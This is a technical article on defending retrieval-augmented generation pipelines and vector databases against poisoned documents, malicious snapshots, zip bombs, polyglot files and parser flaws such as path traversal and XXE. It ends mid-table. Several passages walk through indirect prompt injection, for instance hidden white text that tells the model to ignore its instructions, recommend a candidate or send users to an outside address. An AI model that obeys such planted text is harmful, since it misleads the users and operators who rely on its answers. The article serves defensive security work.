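# Securing retrieval pipelines and vector databases against malicious documents and snapshots

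## How a retrieval system takes in outside data and where it can be attacked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Companies use RAG to draw answers from manuals, policies and support tickets that weren't in the model's training data, and they can correct an answer by replacing a document, without retraining the model. The store is usually a vector database, which keeps each passage with a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question.

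Many of the documents come from people the operator does not control, such as suppliers, customers and job applicants. These outsiders can influence the system in a way they cannot influence an ordinary chatbot. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker can change the system's answers by changing what it retrieves, without touching the model or the prompt that the user sees. Research on RAG security has paid less attention to the software that opens the files. A document or a database backup can exploit a flaw in the program that reads it, which may give the attacker control of the machine as well as the answers.

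### One document from upload to answer

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company's staff ask a help-desk assistant their computer questions. A contractor runs the company's VPN, the encrypted connection that employees use from home. The contractor writes a twelve-page PDF guide to the VPN and uploads it through a supplier portal. The upload starts ingestion, the steps that turn a document into searchable entries in the store.

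The server receives a file name, a declared file type and a string of bytes. All three come from the contractor's computer, so there is no reason to trust any of them. A name can contain directory separators, and a file declared as a PDF may be something else.

The system then converts each document to text. A PDF contains instructions for drawing characters at positions on a page, along with fonts, images and sometimes attached files, and the converter has to interpret all of this to recover the words. This requires complicated code that runs on bytes an outsider chose. The converter also discards most of the formatting, so white text on a white background, which is invisible to anyone who opens the document, can come out as plain text like the rest.

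The system then cuts the text into chunks, which are passages that it stores and retrieves separately. A twelve-page document might produce two dozen chunks of about 200 words, each labeled with its file and page. If the first page carries the warning "draft, do not follow", a chunk retrieved from page nine won't include it.

An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, groups chunking and embedding as the construction of the vector database, which is followed by a retriever and a generator. The database stores one record per chunk, containing an identifier, the embedding, the text and notes about its source. Qdrant, a widely used vector database, calls a record a "point"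 and the data attached to the vector its "payload", which here does not mean malicious code.

Some weeks later an employee asks the assistant how to reconnect the VPN after a password change. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the database compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question vector q and a chunk vector d, each with n numbers:

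cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = (q₁d₁ + … + qₙdₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²))

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. Suppose each vector has two numbers, with the question at (1, 0), chunk A at (0.8, 0.6) and chunk B at (6, 8). Chunk A scores 0.8 and ranks first, while chunk B scores 6/10, or 0.6, because dividing by the lengths cancels its greater size. A database that ranks by the plain dot product skips that division, so it would score the chunks 0.8 and 6 and put B first. An attacker who can write vectors directly could therefore use a longer vector to raise a chunk's rank. Neither score reflects whether a chunk is true or who wrote it.

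The index, the data structure that makes this search fast, returns the identifiers of the k closest vectors, and the database fetches the matching records from storage. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence for vector databases in general. Because k is small, perhaps five, an attacker who wants to change one answer has to get only a few chunks into the top k, however many thousand chunks the store contains.

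The last step adds the selected chunks to the model's prompt. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) models a similar assistant. Its operator writes a fixed system prompt, hidden from users, that sets the chatbot's role and permissions, and a retrieval module adds FAQs and policy documents to the model's context. The model receives the operator's rules, the contractor's paragraphs and the employee's question as one run of text. Prompt injection exploits this by supplying data that the model follows as instructions. In the indirect form, which *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes as particularly relevant to RAG, the instructions arrive in retrieved text, while the employee's question is ordinary.

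### The snapshot's shorter route

Suppose the company also buys a collection of troubleshooting articles from a software vendor. The vendor has already cut, embedded and indexed the articles, and delivers them as a snapshot (some products call it a backup), a file from which a database or collection can be restored. Qdrant's *Snapshots* page defines its snapshots as tar archives containing the data and configuration of one collection on one node at one moment, including all points and payloads. A tar archive packs many files into one, each under a name chosen by whoever made the archive.

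An administrator restores a collection from a snapshot with one call to the database. Qdrant accepts a web address or the path of a file already on the node, and it has a separate method for uploading a snapshot. The database unpacks the archive on its own disk and loads the contents. The company's checks on document upload, conversion and chunking never run, because the snapshot skips those steps. The snapshot also contains precomputed vectors, so nothing guarantees that a vector matches the text stored with it.

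According to Qdrant's reference for the call, a restore also overwrites any data the node holds for that collection, and creates the collection if it does not exist. If the cluster has other live copies of the data, Qdrant by default copies those to the recovered node, and a priority setting determines which version it treats as correct. A careless restore can therefore replace the whole help-desk collection, whereas a bad PDF would add only two dozen chunks to it.

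The file names in the archive pose a different risk. An unpacking routine that uses them without checking them may write outside the restore directory, a flaw known as path traversal. A symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another path, can have the same result. Whether a particular database is vulnerable depends on its code and version.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data from someone outside the operator's control enters a part of the system that acts on it. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) divides the pipeline into modules and treats two trust boundaries as essential. The first is where the system acquires outside documents, and the second is where retrieved passages enter the prompt. In the help-desk case, the contractor's guide crosses the first boundary on the day of the upload and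 the second weeks later, when everyone may have forgotten where it came from.

Both boundaries concern what the text does to the model. Nouyep and colleagues class preprocessing and vector indexing as internal modules that attackers can reach only indirectly, through earlier stages. This classification is reasonable enough for poisoned text, but it fits the converter badly because the converter is the first program to interpret the contractor's bytes. It also fits snapshots badly, because they reach the database's storage without ever having been documents. The catalogue's 12 weakness types, drawn from a standard list of software flaws, do not include path traversal. A reviewer of these systems needs a further boundary around every program that parses or unpacks outside files, regardless of what the text in them says.

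The surveys agree that attacks tend to start at the intake. Of the 38 attacks that Nouyep and colleagues catalogued, 16 begin with document ingestion, and 14 of those are forms of poisoning. Xu and colleagues sorted 64 attack papers by where the attacker first acts, and in 42 of them that point was the corpus. Their category also includes poisoned graphs and agent memories, which probably explains some of the higher share. Of the 56 defence papers in the same survey, only four focus mainly on protecting the corpus, by checking where content came from or tracing a bad answer back to its source. These publication counts show where researchers have worked, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks a real help desk.

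### Valid form, bad content

Checks on incoming data are either syntactic or semantic. Syntactic validation checks whether the input's type, size, structure, names and value ranges are permitted. Semantic validation checks what well-formed input means or does. The distinction is much older than RAG. SAP, the business-software company, requires both at every interface of a component. Its syntactic checks cover data type, length, characters and ranges, and its semantic checks cover the technical and business context. For a retrieval system, that context includes how a passage affects a language model and search results.

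A document can carry hidden instructions into a retrieval system. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, gives the example of a job applicant who submits a résumé containing white text on a white background. The text instructs the model to ignore its other instructions and recommend the candidate. The screening system ingests this text with the rest of the résumé, and when a recruiter later asks about the applicant, the model follows the hidden instruction.

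An attacker could use the same trick in the VPN guide. The file could be a genuine 2-megabyte PDF with an ordinary name, no scripts and no attachments, but with a sentence in white text on page nine that instructs the assistant to send anyone with a password problem to an outside web address. It would correctly pass every syntactic check. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page could expose the sentence, and a filter that looks for instructions to the model might also catch it.

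An attacker can also print the false address in visible black text, as a plain statement that the password portal has moved. Checks for hidden text and for commands to the model then find nothing. To catch the false address, someone has to know the portal's real address, or at least know that a VPN contractor has no authority to announce a new one. Semantic validation here depends on facts about the company that no file scanner has.

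Vectors also need both kinds of check. A program can confirm that an embedding has the right number of values and that each is a finite number. Whether the vector represents the text stored beside it is a semantic question, which the usual protections of a vector database do not address. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a study of hiding data inside embeddings, lists those protections as encryption in transit and at rest, role-based API access and access logs, and notes that none of them examines the embedding itself. It attributes this gap to the early use of vector databases for recommendation systems and public search, where the vectors were not secret and attacks on their integrity were not a concern.

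Syntactic checks are still useful because they protect the programs that process the data later. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists several mitigations for poor input validation. One is to put a distinct parsing layer between raw input and internal data, instead of scattering parser code through a program. For the help desk, that means every outside document goes through a single converter.

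### Two harms, three attackers

An attacker who controls the host can create or change files on the machine (arbitrary file write) or run code there (remote code execution, when done over a network), within the permissions of the process that opened the file. Arbitrary file write often leads to remote code execution, because the attacker can replace a file that the system later runs. When an attacker controls the answers instead, the machine still works as designed. The assistant retrieves a chunk, the model reads it, and the employee gets the attacker's web address.

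An attacker who compromises the host can normally poison the database too, because anyone who can write to the database's files can change its records. Poisoning leads to a host compromise only if the model has tools that can act on the host, such as permission to run commands. To recover from poisoning, the operator has to find and delete the bad chunks. Until then they keep working, because an injection in a RAG corpus does not expire with the session, as the security vendor Invicti notes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). To recover from a host compromise, the operator has to rebuild the machine and replace every password and key it held.

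The controls also differ in how much protection they can guarantee. Correct code can determine whether a path lies inside the restore directory and reject every path that does not. No comparable check exists for text in a prompt. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, contrasts this with databases, where a parameterized query keeps a user's data separate from the command. In a model's context window, instructions and data share one channel, so each mitigation "lowers probability without reaching zero".

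A third possible result is theft of the stored documents. Xu and colleagues count 16 papers on attacks that start there. The main defences against theft, access control and privacy techniques, are a separate subject.

The harm an attacker can cause depends on their access. The weakest attacker can write a document that the system will ingest. The VPN contractor has this access, as does anyone who has stolen the contractor's password. An operator's exposure to this attacker depends heavily on who may submit documents. Nouyep and colleagues sort deployments into internal, authenticated and open sources, and their rules lower four poisoning risks when all sources are internal, but not when sources are authenticated. That seems right for the help desk, where the contractor's login identifies the sender but does not verify the file's contents.

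Someone who supplies a snapshot or an index file has more reach, as the restore above showed, and needs no account on the target. Li and colleagues note that many public datasets on platforms such as Hugging Face come with precomputed embeddings. Users tend to assume that these vectors represent the text and load them directly, so an attacker can upload an altered copy and wait for someone to load it. Li and colleagues describe four ways to plant vectors that surface for most questions, and this one requires the least because the attacker doesn't need access to the target's database or embedding model.

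The remaining attacker can call the database's API, the network requests that programs use to write to, search and manage it. The attacker could get this access through a leaked key, a database exposed without authentication, or a break-in at the help-desk application. With write access, they can bypass the embedding model and pair any text with any vector. With read access, they can export the existing vectors and work out where a planted one would match the most questions. With permission to restore snapshots, they can choose the web address the database loads one from, and so can do anything that an attacker who supplies snapshots can.

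| Attacker can | Entry point | Harm | Control that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a document that the system will ingest | Upload handler and text converter | Control of the host, if either has a flaw | Checks on name, type and size; conversion in a sandbox, an environment that restricts files, network and system functions |
| Write a document that the system will ingest | Extracted text, later a chunk in the prompt | Control of the answers | Checks for hidden text and instructions; limits on who may write on which subject; a record of each chunk's source |
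| Supply a snapshot or index file | Routine that unpacks and loads it | Control of the host | Refusal of unsafe paths and links; a first restore in a disposable, isolated database |
| Supply a snapshot or index file | Restored text and vectors | Control of the answers, possibly across a whole collection | Proof of origin; the same text checks as for documents; embeddings recomputed from the text |
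| Call the database's API | Requests that write records | Control of the answers | Separate keys for reading and writing; writes only through the ingestion service |
| Call the database's API | Requests that restore snapshots or administer the server | Control of the host, if the server has a flaw, and of the answers | No such permission for application keys; no route to these requests from outside networks; prompt security updates |

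The isolation in the third row is still needed when access rules are in place, because an authorised administrator can unknowingly restore a bad file. *Validate All Inputs*, a page of OWASP's developer guide, recommends integrity checks for serialized data (program objects saved as bytes) and loading it in very low-privilege environments such as temporary containers. The same reasoning applies to snapshots and index files.

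### What OWASP's 2026 ranking measures

OWASP also publishes a ranked list of the main security risks in applications built on large language models. The current edition, dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026), ranks prompt injection first, as in 2025, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, down from eighth. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, the ninth entry covers the technology behind RAG, AI memory and semantic search, where weaknesses can let attackers poison retrieval results, extract information or exploit data that the operator has failed to separate properly.

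The list's order comes mostly from a vote by hundreds of practitioners, which counted for three-quarters of the result. Incident data, which the project used for the first time, counted for the other quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, described the change as testing community expertise against real incidents.

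Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP's report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, suggests a reason: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." That may well be right, but the count would also be low if successful injections were rare or if victims failed to notice them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, so a poisoned VPN guide in one company's help desk would probably not appear in any of them.

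A risk's place on the list reflects how much practitioners worry about it across all kinds of language-model applications, adjusted somewhat for recorded incidents. It does not estimate how likely or harmful an attack on a given system would be. For a company that takes documents from outsiders, the ninth entry may deserve more work than several above it. The first and ninth entries overlap whenever a chunk written to rank high in searches also contains an instruction.

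OWASP's vector entry largely leaves out flaws in the host. The 2025 text, whose scope Invicti describes as unchanged in 2026, covers unauthorised access, leaks between users, recovery of text from embeddings, poisoning and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour. It does not mention, for example, a restore that writes files outside its directory. A snapshot from a dishonest vendor arguably belongs under supply chain, the fourth entry, but a reviewer looking for known flaws in a particular database will find more in its security advisories. These identify each flaw by a public CVE number and commonly give a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10.

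## Checking files and records on arrival

The upload handler must accept or reject the contractor's guide before any other program opens it. Simple checks should come first, because every parser that opens a hostile file is another program it might exploit. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* covers most of the file checks below and warns that no single one is enough.

### Sender, size and rate

The handler first identifies who sent the file. OWASP recommends accepting uploads only from registered or otherwise identifiable users, so that the application can restrict what each one uploads. The company also needs the sender's identity if it later has to find every chunk that came from a stolen account. The handler should log the account, the time, the declared file name and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the bytes), and give the log entry an identifier that every chunk from the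 file will carry. It should take the account from the login session, never from a form field the sender filled in.

The next checks limit the size and rate of uploads so that one sender can't exhaust the server. The handler should count bytes as they arrive, because the sender also supplies the declared length and could misstate it. Secodis, a security consultancy, gives 5 MB per file and eight files per user per hour as examples. The UK's Department for Education adds a storage limit per user, which stops a sender from slowly filling the disk while staying within the other limits.

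File size is a poor predictor of how much text the pipeline will have to embed. A 10 MB scanned manual may contain a few thousand words, while 5 MB of plain text makes about 4,000 chunks of 200 words, and the company pays to embed each one. A cap on chunks per file limits this cost.

### Type and name

The handler then checks the file's type against a short list of permitted types, perhaps only PDF and Word's DOCX. A list of forbidden types would let through any format its author forgot to include.

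Some software relies on the Content-Type header to determine a file's type. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a June 2026 advisory on Wertheim's SafeController software, which accepted an upload if this header contained a word such as "pdf" or "png". Any logged-in user could therefore upload any file by changing the header. The header is still useful for catching files of the wrong type uploaded by accident.

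An extension check that matches ".pdf" anywhere in the filename will accept "guide.pdf.php". The handler should decode the filename first, then check only the final extension.

The handler then has to check that the file's content matches its extension. Files in many formats begin with fixed bytes called a signature, such as "%PDF" for a PDF. OWASP considers signatures too easy to fake to rely on alone. A DOCX file is also a zip archive and starts like any other zip, so the handler has to look inside for the parts that a Word document needs. OWASP's *V5*, the file-handling chapter of its Application Security Verification Standard, requires extension and content to match for files inside archives as well.

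Once the handler has determined the file's type, it stores the file under a random name it generates. If it used the contractor's filename as a path, the file could land in another directory or overwrite an existing file. The handler can keep the original name in the log as text, with a length limit, so that the assistant can cite the guide by a title people recognise. The converter should treat the names of attachments inside documents the same way. The web server should not publish the storage directory, and the stored file should not have execute permission.

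### Files valid in two formats

A valid PDF can also be a valid file in another format. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, call any file that is valid in two or more formats a polyglot. Polyglots are possible because programs look for their data in different places. An image viewer reads from the first byte and stops when the picture is complete, while most zip readers start from a directory at the end of the file. If someone appends a zip archive to an image, both programs can open the resulting file. Another method puts the second file inside a comment field of the first.

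Koch and colleagues searched public threat reports and found 15 attack chains that used polyglots, along with 30 sample files. In one chain, the operators of the banking trojan IcedID sent a Windows help file that displayed a harmless window. In the background, the file launched a second Windows program that ran the same bytes as a script. The chains that the paper describes in detail began with phishing emails, so they are evidence that criminals use polyglots, but not that they use them to attack document stores.

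A retrieval pipeline is vulnerable when two of its programs interpret the same file as different formats. A malware scanner might identify a file as a PDF and apply only its PDF rules, while an extraction tool treats it as a zip and unpacks it. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four commercial security products missed all 199 malicious files that combined a JPEG image with a Java archive. They also describe a demonstration in which a digitally signed file showed a small payment when opened as a PDF and a much larger one when opened as a TIFF image. The signature stayed valid because the bytes had not changed. A reviewer at the help desk could likewise approve one text while the converter extracts another.

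Tools for detecting polyglots are of limited help. The best existing tool that Koch and colleagues tested reached an F1 score, which combines missed files and false alarms, of 93.32%, and most of its errors were misses. Their own machine-learning detector reached 99.20%. However, the 13 formats they list for the test data do not include PDF, and they had not explored Office formats, so the score is little evidence of how well the detector would work on the two types that the help desk accepts.

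A better method for images is to load the picture and save only the data needed to display it. This removed the second format from all 392 image polyglots in the sample. For other file types, the handler can at least determine the type once, record it and have the pipeline call the matching converter explicitly, so that no later program has to infer it again.

Even a perfect format detector would miss a PDF that has no second format but exploits a flaw in the program that reads it. OSV's *CVE-2025-55197* (2025) describes such a flaw in versions before 6.0.0 of pypdf, a Python PDF library. A crafted PDF could use up all of a machine's memory as soon as a program read it, by applying a series of decompression steps to one of the file's internal tables.

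### Limits on decompression

That flaw used DEFLATE, the compression method that is also standard in zip archives and therefore in DOCX files. DEFLATE saves space by replacing repeated data with an instruction to copy earlier output. zlib's *Technical Details*, the documentation of a widely used DEFLATE library, derives the maximum expansion from the size of that instruction. It contains a length and a distance, each of which takes at least one bit, and it can produce at most 258 bytes. Two bits of input can thus become 258 bytes of output, and one byte of input can become four times as much:

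4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes

10 MB × 1,032 = 10,320 MB, or about 10.3 GB

Only trivial data, such as a long run of zeros, compresses at close to this ratio. According to the zlib page, typical ratios are between 2:1 and 5:1, so a legitimate 10 MB upload should unpack to 20 to 50 MB.

The figure of 1,032 applies to one compressed stream, and a whole archive can exceed it. If an attacker puts one zip inside another, the two layers together can approach 1,032², or about 1.07 million, which would turn 10 MB into more than 10 TB. *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) shows how an archive can exceed 1,032 without nesting. Many of the archive's entries overlap and share a single block of compressed data, so each additional output file adds only a few dozen bytes to the archive. One such archive of 10 MB expands to 281 TB in a single round of unpacking.

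A company therefore can't find a safe limit by multiplying the upload size by 1,032. It has to start from what honest documents need. The help desk, which accepts zip bundles of Word files up to 10 MB, might reason as follows:

| Limit | Value | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 MB | 10 MB at 5:1 gives 50 MB, doubled for headroom |
| Entries | 1,000 | 20 Word files with up to 40 internal parts each make 800, plus headroom |
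| Nesting depth | 2 | The bundle is one level and a Word file inside it is another |
| Time | 30 seconds | A trial on the company's server takes 5 seconds for 100 MB, and a busy machine may be several times slower |

The first two values are close to those in published code. *IDS04-J. Safely extract files from ZipInputStream*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, limits extraction to about 100 MB and 1,024 entries.

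The unpacking code has to enforce these limits as it writes. An archive lists the unpacked size of each entry, but an attacker can forge that field. The Python guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes a check that tries to read one byte more than the limit. If the extra byte arrives, the entry is too large. Checking the listed sizes beforehand, as V5 requires, still saves time by rejecting files whose listed sizes are over the limit.

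Extraction limits can fail because of how the code counts. OpenSSF's sample code allows 100 MB per file and 1,000 files, so an archive that obeys both limits could still write about 100 GB. The CMU SEI sample is safer because it keeps one total for the whole archive. However, its entry counter skips directories, so an archive containing only directories would never reach the limit. Code that opens an inner archive must also continue with the same counters, or every inner archive gets a new 100 MB allowance.

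Developers should not assume that their zip library does any of this. Python contributors discussed a built-in check in 2019 but preferred a warning in the documentation. In the draft, Song (2019) advised users to limit system resources and compression ratios themselves.

The time limit has to apply to the process doing the work. Böck (2019), in *clamav*, reported that Fifield's sample files caused extreme processor load in ClamAV, an open-source malware scanner. When ClamAV ran as a background service, interrupting the scan did not stop the load. A handler that only stops waiting for the scanner would leave it running, so the operator needs a way to kill the scanning process. The decompression limits should also cover the malware scan, because the scanner unpacks archives too.

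Fifield recommends running the parser in a sandbox that caps its time, memory and disk space. Inspecting the archive first with a separate program is a weaker defence, since two zip parsers can list different files for the same archive. The operating system enforces the sandbox's caps however the archive is parsed. Entry paths need a separate check for path traversal.

Images can also expand when decoded. A scan of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels takes 3.6 GB of memory at four bytes per pixel, even if the file is small. V5 requires applications to reject images above a maximum pixel size. The handler can usually read an image's dimensions from the file's header before decoding the picture.

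### Quarantine

A new file should wait in a holding area that no converter reads, and leave it only after passing every check. If a check crashes or times out, the file stays there. If files instead entered the pipeline unless a check rejected them, an attacker could get a file through by crashing the checker.

The handler moves rejected files to quarantine with the log entry and the reason for rejection. Staff can then find out whether the contractor's export program is broken or someone is probing the portal. Quarantined files should count toward the sender's storage limit and expire after a set time, or an attacker could fill the disk with them. Staff should be careful about checking rejected files with public scanning services, because OWASP warns that these can leak data, and a rejected support ticket may contain a customer's details.

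### Records sent directly to the database

A program that calls the database's API sends finished records, which skip all the file checks. The ingestion service should be the only program with permission to write, and it should hold every record to a schema, a set of rules for its fields. The help desk's schema might look like this, with vectors of four numbers instead of several hundred to keep the arithmetic visible:

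| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| id | A UUID (a 128-bit identifier in a fixed format) |
| vector | Exactly 4 numbers, each finite as a 32-bit value, with a length (norm) from 0.99 to 1.01 |
| text | 1 to 4,000 characters |
| file_id | The identifier of an entry in the upload log |
| page | A whole number from 1 to 2,000 |
| Any other field | Reject the record |

The four records below have a valid id, text, file_id and page, and differ only in what the table shows:

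| Record | Vector | Extra field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | None | Accepted: length √(4 × 0.25) = 1 |
| B | (5, 5, 5, 5) | None | Rejected: length 10 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 10³⁹) | None | Rejected: the last number is too large for 32 bits |
| D | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | approved_by: "IT" | Rejected: unknown field |

The length rule matters most in a database that ranks by dot product, where record B would get ten times record A's score. The permitted range is for embedding models that produce vectors of length 1. For other models, the company can measure the range on its own documents. The rule also excludes a vector of zeros, for which cosine similarity would require dividing by zero.

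Record C shows why the service should check numbers in the format the database will store. The number 10³⁹ is legal in a request and fits in a 64-bit float, but the largest 32-bit float is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so converting the number to 32 bits can produce infinity. Infinities and "not a number" values can make search scores meaningless.

Record D would do no harm until someone configured the assistant to prefer approved passages. The service should set the fields that affect trust or access, because it can identify the sender's account. It should also record which embedding model produced each vector, because two models can produce vectors that have the same length but aren't comparable.

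Checking that an identifier is valid is not enough, because in many databases writing a record with an existing identifier replaces the old record. A client that can choose identifiers can therefore overwrite a chunk of company policy. The service should generate the identifiers of new records itself, and allow an update only when the old record came from the same source.

Write permissions limit the remaining risk. The contractor's account can add documents only to a collection of vendor guides, IT staff can write to the policy collection, and the assistant's key can read both collections but write to neither. The ingestion service needs a key that can write to both, so it must check the sender's permissions on every request. Otherwise, the contractor could add a document to the policy collection by naming that collection in an upload. Bulk imports and requests that change only metadata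 need the same checks, because an attacker could otherwise use them to get around these permissions.

### What still gets through

A guide with a false portal address still passes every check, and so does a PDF that exploits an unknown flaw in the converter. If someone steals a contractor's password and uploads a file, the log will record the contractor as the source. A vector that satisfies the schema can still lie close to the vectors of questions an attacker wants to target.

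Rate limits do little to prevent poisoning. An account limited to eight files an hour, at 24 chunks per file, can still add 192 chunks an hour, and the assistant reads perhaps five for each answer.

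## Converting documents to text in isolation

When the contractor's guide leaves the holding area, a converter opens it and extracts the text. The earlier checks limit which files reach the converter, but they can't establish that it will handle a permitted file safely. Each format needs its own parser, and one converter may combine parsers from many projects.

Document parsers have a long record of flaws. Apache Tika's *Security* page lists more than 50 past flaws in Tika, an open-source toolkit that extracts text from many kinds of file, or in the libraries it uses. Most of them let a file trap the parser in a loop or use up its memory, but a few let an attacker read files or run commands on the server.

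Newer converters have similar problems. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Docling package* lists 14 entries from 2026 for Docling, an open-source Python converter. In one, the parser for OpenDocument files treated an image reference as a path on the server's disk and ignored the settings that control such access in Docling's other parsers. In another, the code checked a limit on the number of files in an archive only after loading the full list into memory, so the limit had no effect. An operator could have been vulnerable to both even with every option set correctly.

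A flaw in the converter does more damage when the converter has credentials or can reach internal servers. If it runs inside the ingestion service, for example, it may be able to read the key that grants write access to every collection.

Attackers have already used a converter to try to steal credentials. Programs on a cloud machine can get temporary credentials from its metadata service, a web server at a fixed internal address. *IMDS Abused*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers looked for programs that rarely contact this service and found pandoc, which converts between markup formats. An attacker had submitted HTML documents with a frame pointing to the metadata service, and pandoc tried to load it. The web service that ran pandoc had not switched on the protections that pandoc's documentation recommends for untrusted HTML. The attempt failed because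 the machine's metadata service required a session token, which a frame can't request. The attacker could still reach other internal servers.

### An attachment name that became a path

Unstructured is an open-source Python library that extracts text from documents and splits it into chunks. Suppose the help desk uses it and starts accepting old support tickets as Outlook message files (.msg). Versions before 0.18.18 had a path traversal flaw, CVE-2025-64712, in the code that processes these files.

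In *DESTRUCTURED*, Attias (2026), a researcher at the security company Cyera, traces the flaw through the library's code. The library first extracts the message's text, sender and recipients. It then saves each attachment in a temporary directory to work out its type and extract its text. To build the saved copy's path, the library joined the directory's path to the attachment's original name, which the sender had chosen.

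In a path, two dots mean the parent directory. If the temporary directory is /tmp/ticket and the attachment's name is "../notes.txt", the library writes to /tmp/notes.txt, outside the temporary directory. A name with more "../" steps can reach any directory on the disk. The sender also controls the attachment's contents, so the result is an arbitrary file write.

Attias lists several targets an attacker could overwrite to run code, including startup scripts, scheduled jobs and the file of authorized SSH keys. The article's example overwrites the root account's SSH keys file, which works only if the library runs as root. Replacing one of the converter's Python files may require fewer permissions, because the account that runs a program often owns its files.

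OSV's *GHSA-gm8q-m8mv-jj5m* (2026), which carries the maintainers' advisory, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 but limits it to applications that have turned on attachment processing with process_attachments=True. The help desk is not exposed while it accepts only PDF and DOCX files. Operators who can't upgrade to 0.18.18 can set the option to False for untrusted messages, refuse .msg files or check the attachment names first.

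Unstructured's fix converts backslashes to forward slashes, keeps only the last part of the name and removes control characters. If nothing usable is left, the library calls the file "unknown". The same commit changes the code for ordinary email files, although the advisory mentions only Outlook messages. Anyone relying on the workaround should therefore switch off attachments for both file types. Generating a new name, as the upload handler does, would have made this cleanup unnecessary.

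Unstructured released the fix on 7 November 2025, nine days after Attias reported the flaw, but did not publish the CVE until 3 February 2026. The company told Attias that large customers who ran the software on their own machines needed time to upgrade. Aikido (2025), a security company's vulnerability feed, had listed the flaw by 14 November, so outsiders could evidently learn of it from the new release. Companies that updated only in response to CVE alerts stayed vulnerable for 88 days after the fix, and an attacker could have found the flaw in the same way. There is no evidence that anyone did, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, knew of no exploitation on 4 February, according to its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712*.

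A company may also run the library without knowing it. Attias notes that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building RAG applications, can call it on a developer's behalf. A reviewer should search the packages installed on the server for the library, because the developers' list of dependencies may not include it.

### A PDF that makes the parser read other files

A PDF can contain a form written in XML, a text format for structured data. An XML document can define an entity, a name that the parser replaces with specified content. An external entity takes that content from a file path or a web address. If a parser accepts external entities, an outsider can submit a document that makes the server open a file or send a network request. This attack is called XML external entity injection, or XXE.

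Allison (2025), in *CVE-2025-66516*, announced a critical flaw of this kind in Apache Tika, which an attacker could trigger with a crafted XFA form inside a PDF. The notice corrected an earlier one, CVE-2025-54988, which had listed only Tika's PDF module as affected. The faulty code was in a separate package, tika-core, from version 1.13 to 3.2.1. Users who had upgraded the PDF module but not tika-core were still vulnerable, though they had good reason to think they were safe. The earlier notice also omitted that in Tika 1.x the PDF parser is in the tika-parsers package. Operators should check that tika-core itself is at version 3.2.2 or later.

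Published accounts disagree about the flaw's severity. OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) gives a score of 9.8, while The Hacker News (2025) reports the maximum of 10. *Maximum severity XXE vulnerability in Apache Tika*, by the security vendor Field Effect, lists remote code execution as a possible result. Allison's notice does not, and Apache Tika's glossary describes XXE only as a way to access data on the system. The effects to plan for are file reads, network requests and denial of service.

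In a retrieval system, the contents of a stolen file can end up in the assistant's answers. If the parser inserts them into the extracted text, the pipeline will chunk and store them with the rest of the document. Anyone allowed to query the assistant could then retrieve, for example, a password from the server's configuration. One of the Docling flaws that GitLab lists allowed a LaTeX document to copy local files into the converted output.

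Developers can remove XML external entity (XXE) flaws by configuring the parser to refuse external entities. Docling's developers did this after finding XXE in their parser for US patent files, according to OSV's *GHSA-m88r-rg27-5xfg* (2026). The new configuration still accepts the declarations that genuine patent files need. The advisory lists file reads and network requests among the effects, but its score of 7.5 reflects only the loss of availability, so a reviewer who sorts advisories by score could underrate it.

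### Designing the converter's sandbox

Fixing known flaws does not protect against unknown ones. Apache Tika's *Security Model* tells operators to assume that a hostile file may crash, hang or take over the parsing process. Operators therefore need to enforce the important restrictions from outside the converter, where they still apply if an attacker controls it.

Tika 4 can parse each document in a separate Java process with limits on memory and time, so the main application keeps running if a file crashes the parser. For this reason, Apache Tika's developers advise against ever running the parser in the same process as a search system. But a separate process that runs as the same user on the same machine can usually open the same files and reach the same servers, so it would not stop an XXE attack from reading a key.

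The help desk can divide the work between a dispatcher and a converter. The dispatcher takes files from the holding area and passes results to the rest of the pipeline, but never parses a document. For each file it starts a new converter, sends it the bytes, reads back the text and destroys the converter. The converter runs under these restrictions:

| Restriction | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
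| Lifetime | One document, starting from a clean copy of the software | Keeps one sender's file from affecting another's |
| User | An unprivileged account with no special kernel permissions | Limits what a hijacked parser can do |
| Files | Read-only, apart from 500 MB of temporary disk | Protects programs and startup files |
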